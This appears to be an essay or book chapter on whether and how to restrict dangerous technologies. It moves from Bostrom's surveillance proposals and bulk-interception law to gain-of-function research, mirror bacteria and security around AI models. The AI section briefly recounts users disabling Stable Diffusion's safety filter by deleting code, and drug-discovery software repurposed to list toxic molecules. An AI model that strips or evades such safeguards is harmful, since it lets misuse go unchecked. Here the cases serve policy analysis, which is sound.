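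Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, new capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve its most dangerous cooperation problems, and people have widely varying motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

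He describes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | By accident, from a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange" matter | Hardly, since nobody knows what to stop |
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Yes, and it may be essential |
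| 2a | A few powerful actors have reason to cause destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Probably not, and it might make wars worse |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Usually unnecessary, since the state can penalise polluters later |

### What a ban on glass would take

Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technology, changing what people want, much more effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two would be useful but insufficient.

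Stopping all technological development would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and Nick Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Narrower limits can make sense. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to a bomb. He also favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, known as differential technological development, though a delay doesn't solve a problem that lasts for centuries.

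The easy nukes scenario shows what stricter limits might involve. The American government could ban nuclear physics outside secure facilities, but it couldn't explain the ban without spreading the idea. Dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could instead ban the weapon's ingredients. Metal is too common to eliminate, so officials would have to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets. To find what people had hidden, they would need mass surveillance, with paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

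Changing the motives of even half the would-be attackers might reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose that a million people would use a new weapon if they could, and that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would save civilisation only if the number needed were between 500,000 and a million, which has about a 5% chance. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

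That leaves policing and global governance. To show how intensive policing could become, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output. If one attack from anywhere could kill billions, every country would have to take part or adopt something equally reliable.

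With the tags, a government would not need to ban windows and batteries, because officers could step in when somebody started to build a bomb. Total surveillance is therefore a substitute for a broad ban as well as a way to enforce one. The wheat researcher could keep her DNA synthesiser if she let the government watch her all the time, including when she wasn't using it.

The system would also make mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be destroyer and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Out of 8 billion people, it would flag about 8 million innocent people and at most 8,000 dangerous ones. This error rate may be tolerable if the people flagged are only questioned politely. But Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

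He does not recommend building the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the possibility that it is true gives people one more reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which they should weigh against reasons he mostly leaves aside. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials, and DNA synthesis provided as a service by a few closely monitored companies. These measures would monitor particular workplaces and industries, so they would not stop someone from making a weapon out of glass and batteries.

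### A libertarian's doubt

Michael Huemer, who argued in his defence of gun ownership that any ban needs strong justification, makes a similar argument in *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer 2020) and calls it hard to answer. As technology advances, it produces larger effects at lower cost, and people can use almost anything powerful to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and somebody will do it because there are billions of people with very different ideas.

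Huemer considers three solutions. The first is tight control of the most dangerous technologies, which has worked so far because there are few of them, but a society may not know in advance what to control. The second, defensive technology, has the same problem, and attack is usually cheaper than defence. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, replied that the United States would build more missiles. The third is constant monitoring of everyone, government officials above all. Huemer leaves a fourth entry blank and asks his readers to fill it in.

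One reader, Matthew Skene, suggested making manufacturers and sellers liable for what customers do with dangerous products. He thought gun sellers would then immediately set up thorough background checks, because they would have to pay for a wrongful death. For ordinary weapons, this could replace much of the state's surveillance, though sellers would collect the information instead. Because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, liability would help less to prevent one.

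The argument depends heavily on how many people would use such a weapon and how easy it would be to make. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe, and that we may not have to assume technology will keep developing. The first objection has force if the weapon requires a skilled team, because a handful of would-be destroyers scattered around the world may never find each other, but it has much less if one amateur is enough. The second makes restriction an option again, at least for technologies whose danger people can foresee.

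Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more optimistic about foreseeing dangerous technologies. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part, because he knows what each group of parts does. A good map would allow narrow bans in place of general monitoring. But the mechanic works on a car that somebody has already designed, while the map would have to cover weapons nobody has discovered yet. It would also be useful to anyone who wanted to build one.

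### The watchers as a danger

Huemer observes that, until now, only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people. This complicates an argument for giving governments more power. When a reader told him that the state is itself an existential risk, Huemer agreed, but said that this doesn't settle what to do about dangerous individuals.

A government that could see everything would be very hard to remove, because its opponents couldn't organise in secret. If it were a world government, they would also have nowhere to flee. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He also sees a danger in building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But waiting is dangerous too, because if a blogger explained how anyone could use a new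 laboratory result to kill millions, the authorities might have only days or hours to respond.

The danger from a surveillance system grows the longer it exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that surveillance lowers the chance of a private catastrophe this century from 10% to 2%, but that each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody uses it to establish a permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of tyranny is about 9.5%. If the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the system does more harm than good. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the system would do more good than harm, but nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten.

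Surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. Heavier policing might make more people want destruction, which would seem to justify even heavier policing. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence about real terrorists. But even a small effect could matter, because in a world of easy nukes a few additional embittered people could destroy several cities.

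Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a worse one started in a panic. He adds that designers could divide control by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system works, and by showing each official only the information she needs.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes up the second idea in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and that the work has rarely been divided among people with different motives. He finds this encouraging because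 it means designers haven't yet tried some obvious improvements.

Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen. This is some evidence that collecting information doesn't inevitably lead to persecution. A republican would reply that having unchecked power over people is wrong even if it is used kindly, and that a company without a police force has less opportunity to persecute people than a government does. Nielsen only sketches his proposal, leaving the design for later work, and says that people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like the Panopticon.

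### What people stop reading

Even if nobody misuses it, surveillance can deter people from doing lawful things because they fear the consequences of being seen. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*. Jonathon Penney, a legal researcher, looked for one among Wikipedia readers after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in June 2013 how extensively the NSA monitored the internet. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the revelations. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016).

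Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic to the Wikipedia articles fell by nearly 30%, and fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive for privacy. The larger drop matters because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not obviously affect the sensitive topics most.

Still, the study can't establish how large the effect was. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so some of the change may be unrelated to Snowden. The figures count only page visits, so we don't know whether the missing readers gave up or found the information elsewhere. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, but a government is unlikely to tell a random half of its citizens that it is watching them. The result also concerns the effect of publicity about surveillance, because the NSA was already monitoring people before June 2013, when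 most of them didn't know enough about it to be afraid.

However, secrecy is not a good way to avoid the chilling effect, because people can't challenge a programme they have never heard of. If a government announced that it was monitoring what people read to enforce a ban on some biological tool, students might avoid reading about pathogens, including those who would have gone on to develop vaccines. Keeping the monitoring secret would give the government unchecked power over them.

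Bostrom quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez that illustrates this second cost. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which for many years the police switch on only with a warrant and always use lawfully. Someone who cares only about non-interference may find little to object to while the cameras are off. But from the day they are installed, each family's privacy depends on the restraint of whoever controls the switch, so someone who cares about domination will object from the start.

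### What a court required of bulk interception

Snowden's revelations also led to *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), in which journalists and campaign groups challenged Britain's *bulk interception*. The intelligence services collected huge numbers of communications from internet cables and then searched them. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception was not unlawful in itself. States may use it to discover threats they don't yet know about, so they don't need grounds to suspect each person whose messages they collect.

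The court treated interception as a process that intrudes further at each stage. A service first collects messages in bulk, then filters them with *selectors*, such as an email address. Analysts read what remains, and the service may then keep or share the results. The court required a body independent of the government to authorise the operation at the outset, the service to assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies to supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards.

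Britain's system at the time failed in three ways. A government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not state the kinds of selectors the service would use. Analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal authorisation. The court found that the system violated the right to privacy and, because it gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material, the right to freedom of expression.

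These requirements address domination more than interference. They let the state collect a lot, but make it answer to somebody outside the government. Republicans who think reliable public rules are enough to check power would welcome this, while those who think the people affected must share control would want more. The case was about communications and national security, so applying it to the enforcement of a technology ban extends it. Still, a government that wanted to read everyone's messages to find illegal DNA synthesisers would presumably need at least these safeguards. The freedom tag would be much harder to defend, because it also records people when they aren't communicating with anyone.

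### Bans that need little watching

Many bans don't require such broad surveillance. The world has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without searching every home, partly because bombs require material that few places can make. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is believed to have had one. Inspectors can concentrate on enrichment plants and reactors, whose owners usually know that running them involves inspection. One of the strictest restrictions on any technology can therefore be enforced by monitoring particular places.

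A ban also needs less monitoring if a few companies supply something that everybody else needs. Proposals to track AI chips rely on this. It is also why Bostrom would prefer to have a few monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. The wheat researcher would send her designs to one of these companies and receive the DNA by post. She would lose some privacy and independence, since the company could see her work and refuse her order. If there were only two or three of them, she would need a right of appeal for the same reason that laboratory staff need one against a director who controls their badges.

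A ban is hard to enforce without surveillance when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and easy to copy. A person can keep a small machine in a cupboard, and a digital file can be in a thousand places an hour after it is published. To find every copy, police would have to search ordinary people's homes and computers. Requiring people to register what they own would help only with those willing to register.

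The amount of surveillance a ban needs also depends on how many breaches a society can tolerate. Cars are everywhere, but a limit on their emissions doesn't require constant monitoring of drivers, because a few cheats make little difference to the climate and the state can fine them later. A ban on a virus that could kill millions has to stop the first breach. That may require little surveillance if only a dozen laboratories could make the virus, but it would require a great deal if anyone could make it at home, and the ban might fail even then.

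A ban on a cheap and easily copied technology is therefore easiest to enforce before the technology spreads. In the easy nukes scenario, the authorities would have to search for pieces of glass that had been lying around for decades. A government that banned a new kind of home synthesiser while only one company made it could inspect that company and leave everyone else alone. But it would then know very little about the machine's dangers or benefits, so the presumption in favour of the inventor would be hard to overcome. If it waited ten years for better evidence, it might have a much stronger case for the ban, but it might also have to collect machines from every school.

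## Whether protection can be enough: pathogen research and mirror bacteria

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980. A government that bans a technology early knows little about its effects, but if it waits, people may come to depend on the technology. This makes it hard to settle whether protection can keep the harm tolerable, and the choice between protection and restriction most often depends on the answer.

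The argument for trying protection first follows from the third step of the proportionality test. A government should restrict a technology only if protection has failed or will probably fail, and the usual way to find out whether protection works is to try it. For example, engineers learned to make cars safer by studying crashes.

The counter-argument is that this method works only if society can survive the failure and correct it. Suppose a technology gives its users 100 units of benefit. If protection fails, the first accident does 200 units of harm, and the government then bans the technology before a second accident. Relying on protection is better than an immediate ban as long as the chance of failure is below 50%. But if nobody can stop the harm once it starts, and the first accident does a million units of harm, the chance of failure would have to be below 1 in 10,000.

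Harm of the second kind may keep growing even after people notice it and try to stop it. It is often called irreversible, but that word can mislead, because every death is irreversible. A mistaken ban can also cause deaths, for example among patients who needed a cure that nobody was allowed to look for. But the government can lift the ban when it discovers the mistake, whereas it may have no way to stop an organism that is already spreading.

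### Twelve years of American policy

*Gain-of-function research* alters a pathogen so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made bird flu viruses spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They hoped to learn whether bird flu could start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses might escape, or that somebody might copy the method.

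In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Earlier that year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington. The pause gave experts time to assess the risks and benefits of the research.

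The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a panel reviewed proposals to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen before the health department funded them. One condition for approval was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The principle of the least restrictive means usually requires the government to show that a milder rule would not work, but this condition put the burden of proof on the researcher.

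West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, describe a later policy that combined this review with the older rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Two days later, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June, NIH told grant holders to search their existing projects for this research and refused to consider exceptions.

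The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, making a vaccine less effective, and recreating an extinct agent. A federal review board can recommend funding a project that only might produce such an outcome, but the researchers must have a plan to keep the project out of the prohibited category.

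For these borderline projects, the plan can include cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory and early warnings to journals. Prohibited research gets no federal money however secure the laboratory is, because the government specifies that the plan is "not a plan on how to allow" such work. But the government also says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm when they classify a project. Deciding what the ban covers therefore involves some of the balancing that the ban seems to rule out.

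The mousepox experiment shows how hard that decision can be. The virus killed vaccinated mice, so a proposal to repeat the work would probably count as an attempt to make a vaccine less effective. But the Australian team had not set out to defeat a vaccine. If nobody had foreseen the result, the new policy would have allowed the experiment to begin, and the researchers would have had to stop and notify the government within 24 hours of realising what they had made. The virus would already have existed by then, so a restriction can come too late, just as protection can.

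The policy is also narrower than a legal ban. It doesn't prohibit privately funded research, because the government says that would require legislation, but institutions that take federal money must report such work every year. A virologist who loses a grant may never have had a right to the money, and she can still look for another funder. If restrictions need a stronger justification, this makes the policy easier to defend than a criminal law. However, if nearly all the money in her field comes from the government, losing the grant may end her work just as a legal ban would.

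NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He supports the ad hoc review of borderline work because no list can cover everything scientists might do. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

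Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until its own requirements are in place. Some of these projects may turn out to be permissible, but their researchers can't continue them while they wait to learn whether the ban applies.

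### What the accident record shows

Segal's proposal depends on how well good facilities and training contain pathogens. 24 часа's *200 души умират при 6 хил. инцидента, проучвайки най-опасните вируси и бактерии* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, collects figures from the main reviews of laboratory infections. By 1976 Sulkin and Pike had described 3,921 cases and 164 deaths. In 2006 Harding and Byers put the total at 5,527 cases and 204 deaths, and warned that nobody could know the true number without a central reporting system. Blacksell and colleagues, who used broader criteria, found 309 infections and 8 deaths between 2000 and 2021.

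The last figure, about 14 infections a year worldwide, includes only reported infections, and nobody knows how many hours people spent working with pathogens, so we can't use it to work out how often containment fails. The reviews also count mostly laboratory workers who fell ill, whereas the case for a ban depends on how often a pathogen gets out and keeps spreading.

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working in a building with a smallpox laboratory. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and one of them passed it to her mother, who died. In both cases containment failed, but health workers provided a second layer of protection by tracing and quarantining the people who might have caught the disease, and the outbreak ended.

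A hypothetical example shows how much the second layer matters. Suppose 50 laboratories each have a 0.2% chance a year of letting a virus escape. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one escape is about 86%, even though any single laboratory could probably operate for centuries without one. The chance of an uncontrolled outbreak is also about 86% if health workers can't stop any escapes, but it falls to about 10% if they stop 95% of them.

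An enhanced virus might spread faster than health workers could trace infections, so past success in controlling smallpox and SARS is weak evidence that protection would be enough for the most dangerous experiments. It is better evidence about ordinary pathogen research, where it favours safer laboratories and better public health services over a ban.

Both layers depend on people admitting that something went wrong. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died in October 2026, and rumours spread that she had broken a test tube of plague bacteria. *The Plague That Never Wasn't* (Rasmussen, 2026) reports that Russia told the World Health Organization (WHO) that she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause and that no accident had occurred. That may be true, but a government would have reasons to say the same after a leak. The biosecurity expert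 Filippa Lentzos, quoted in Hindustan Times' *The plague may have escaped from a lab in Siberia*, finds the lack of transparency worrying.

The United States is trying to improve its own records of laboratory accidents. NIH's existing biosafety guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so accidents with ordinary pathogens can go unreported. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the guidelines to all biohazards. According to a table of changes that NIH (2026) published with the draft, institutions would have to report any confirmed or possible laboratory infection, any release that could endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest levels of containment. Scientists who want to replace the ban with better protection should welcome these reports, which would provide some of the evidence their argument lacks.

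### Why mirror bacteria are different

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each. For example, proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

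In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field, and changed their minds while writing a 299-page analysis of the risks. This makes the warning more credible, because they were arguing against work they might have wanted to do.

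Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists reasoned that reversed molecules might go unrecognised in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the scientists thought a sturdy one might still survive and spread.

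Laboratory containment is the obvious alternative to a ban. But if a mirror bacterium escaped, the second layer of protection that ended the outbreaks in Birmingham and Beijing might not exist, because health workers can't quarantine soil, insects or wild plants as they can people. Containment would therefore have to work perfectly for as long as anybody kept the organism, and stop staff from deliberately removing it. Even that would not be enough if other laboratories, perhaps less careful ones, learned to make their own.

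Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a 2026 strategy from RAND, an American research institute, that reaches the same conclusion. RAND argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It expects few reliable warning signs before then, so watching developments and adjusting the rules would give little protection.

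Scientists disagree about mirror life less than one might expect. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees about this. But some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, and RAND expects that others might try because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, reports that British government science advisers stressed the uncertainty. The reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system, but might also make it worse at infecting normal cells.

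Making a mirror bacterium to resolve this uncertainty would be a mistake, because the experiment might cause the catastrophe. But banning anything that someone can connect to a sufficiently terrible outcome would also be a mistake, since people can imagine such an outcome for almost any technology. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger than that, because it rests on established biology and a ban would give up very little. Hardly anyone needs a living mirror bacterium, and scientists could keep using individual mirror molecules to develop drugs that last longer in the body, because those molecules can't reproduce.

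This makes a ban on mirror bacteria easier to justify than a ban on gain-of-function research, even to someone who thinks innocent people deserve strong protection against restrictions. A virologist who studies bird flu can point to vaccines her work might improve. A scientist who wants to build a mirror cell can appeal to curiosity and freedom of inquiry, which matter, but she has to weigh them against a possible harm to everyone on Earth.

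It is harder to decide how to treat research that leads towards a mirror bacterium without being intended to create one. Banning every step would deprive drug developers of useful molecules, but banning only the last step might leave so little work that one careless laboratory could finish it. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established way to decide which research governments should restrict and which they should only monitor. Protection may well be enough for the steps before the last. For example, suppliers could check who orders certain materials, and funders could ask what a project is for.

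So far, official bodies have issued more advice than binding rules. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, that WHO considers the technology at least a decade away, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it. The US government has gone further by counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, in a footnote to its July policy, so it can't receive federal funding.

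Governments have occasionally banned a technology before anyone used it. In 1995 the United Nations adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Anders Sandberg gives this example in *Differential Technology Development*, where he surveys past bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Mirror bacteria seem to meet the first two conditions for now, but they don't meet the third, because scientists in many countries could work on them.

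Sandberg explains why that matters with the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose that 20 laboratories are able to build a mirror bacterium, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*.

Even if all 20 laboratories were well-meaning and fairly careful, one of them would probably still build it. This is an argument for a common rule that does not depend on each laboratory's confidence in its own safeguards.

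### Building the defences first

Sandberg concludes from his survey that no ban is completely reliable. If he is right, society also needs a way to cope when one fails. One approach, which Bostrom favours, is *differential technology development*, which aims to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Sandberg suggests that history might have gone much better if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, since they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

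Sandberg distinguishes several ways one technology can make another less dangerous. A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous technology, as when engineers added electronic locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A *defensive technology* reduces the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does for a virus. A *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. For gain-of-function research, he suggests working on vaccines against whole classes of pathogens and building weak points into the viruses scientists study.

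This is mostly protection rather than restriction, because nobody has to give anything up. It also turns the unilateralist's curse into an advantage. If 20 foundations each have a 5% chance of recognising that a defensive project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one funds it is again about 64%, and one may be enough. Sandberg adds that scientists usually resist funding cuts but welcome new money, so speeding up a good technology is politically easier than slowing down a bad one.

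*Defensive acceleration*, or "d/acc", is a related idea that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised in 2023. He wanted people to build technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better air filtration, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. His approach puts less weight on delay than differential technology development does, and reflects more suspicion of central authority. Cleaner air in a school protects the children against many diseases without anyone having to watch them or decide what they may own. Someone who worries about domination therefore has a good reason to prefer d/acc to Bostrom's more drastic forms of surveillance.

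But we can't always tell in advance which technologies will be defensive. Sandberg describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used his book to design a stealth bomber. A foundation that funds biology could make a similar mistake. Sandberg replies that some cases are fairly clear, particularly when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. Making a virus more transmissible, for example, could clearly be dangerous.

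A genuinely defensive technology can still help an attacker. A vaccine protects civilians, but a state with a secret weapons programme could give it to its soldiers before releasing the disease. Research on defences can also produce the danger it is meant to prevent. Fouchier and Kawaoka could call their experiments defensive because they wanted to help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics could call the same experiments the creation of a pandemic virus. Someone told to "build defences first" still couldn't tell from that instruction which description is right.

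These objections are weakest for defences that work against many threats and are of little use to an attacker. An air filter in a hospital doesn't require anyone to make a new virus, and it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from it. The objections are strongest for a defence against one particular organism, because its designers may need to study or create that organism.

Another objection is that the defence may arrive too late. Sandberg thinks technological solutions work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem, when people can agree on whether they have succeeded, and when they improve on something that already exists. A new influenza vaccine meets all three conditions. A defence against mirror bacteria would have no existing tool to improve on, and entirely new tools may take too long to develop or never work.

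Delay can make up for some of this. Suppose that, without a restriction, the first mirror bacterium would appear in ten to 30 years, as Glickstein estimates, with every date in that range equally likely, and that an adequate defence would take 20 years to develop. There is then a 50% chance that the bacterium comes first. If a ban postponed it by ten years, the defence would be ready in time. On these figures, a government that wanted to rely on protection would need a restriction first.

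The figures hold only if somebody knows how to build the defence and can tell when it is adequate. Researchers can test an influenza vaccine against the virus, but they could not test a defence against a living mirror bacterium without first making the bacterium. They would have to rely on indirect evidence from mirror molecules and computer models. A government might accept such evidence as a reason to prepare for an accident, but it should demand much more before lifting the ban.

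## Security measures around AI systems

The leading AI developers keep their best models on their own computers, let customers send requests over the internet, and refuse some of those requests, much as a company can keep a DNA synthesiser locked up and print DNA from designs its customers send in. To guard against misuse, they secure the models against theft, check who their customers are, monitor what customers do, and contain AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). All four measures look like protection because they leave the technology lawful to use, but a customer check can shut out someone with an excellent reason to use a model, and containment limits software rather than a person.

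### Locking up the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, protected a model still in development by encrypting its weights, testing it in isolated environments, restricting its access to networks and tools, and adding monitoring. These steps limit both thieves and the company's own staff. They restrict liberty very little, because no outsider had a right to the weights.

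But a lock on weights also gives the developer a kind of control that a freezer lock does not. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer that keeps them can let people use the model without being able to copy it, which Shevlane calls *structured access*. This requires *use controls*, which govern who may use the system and for what, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop people from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

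Restrictions built into an AI system are easy to remove when users can edit its code. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem. Shevlane describes Microsoft researchers who worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, often produced offensive text, so they released it without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online could use the whole chatbot, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. Shevlane concludes that no amount of information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. A developer also can't take back what it has published, but if it provides access without publishing the model, it can withdraw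 a capability that turns out to be harmful.

The other controls therefore depend on weight security. It keeps thieves from taking the model, but it also means that everyone else has to use the model on the developer's terms. Structured access is as hard as the badge reader to classify as either restriction or protection against misuse. It includes securing systems against theft, vetting customers, and training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill. Shevlane also counts laboratories that screen DNA orders, and mentions proposals to build locks into DNA synthesisers to limit what they can print. In each case the owner controls how other people interact with the technology. The wheat researcher might hardly notice some of these controls, while others could end her work.

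### Checking customers

AI policy researchers Anderljung and Hazell sort measures against misuse by when they act. In their *Misuse Chain*, someone acquires the capabilities to do harm and misuses them, the misuse leads to harm, and society responds. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one victim. An AI developer could stop its system from writing the message, an email provider could screen it out, or the police could prosecute the sender.

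Anderljung and Hazell class identity checks and content filters as capability restrictions, along with export controls on computer chips and secrecy orders on patents. Identity checks are usually considered security and chip bans restrictions, but the grouping is reasonable because all these measures reduce what a would-be criminal can do. Like the crime prevention charts, though, the category shows little about the burden on everyone else, which may range from a few minutes spent passing an identity check to losing the technology because the chips can't be bought.

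Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later in the chain of misuse, because restrictions on capabilities tend to prevent legitimate uses as well as misuse. If someone asks a model how to break into a network, the developer often can't tell whether he is a criminal or works for the network's owner. Police who investigate later can see what he did with the answer. This presumption against restriction rests on precision rather than rights, so it disappears if the restriction is precise enough.

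Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction on capabilities is easier to justify when later measures are inadequate, the harm would be large, and the restriction hardly affects good uses. In one of their cases, two researchers tested in 2021 whether drug-discovery software could find poisons instead. Within hours it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A whole population is hard to defend against poison, and prosecution would come too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour keeping such software on the developer's servers, filtering out highly toxic results, and letting researchers who need those results apply for approval.

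To compare the gains with the losses, they propose estimating a measure's *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*:

*Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio.*

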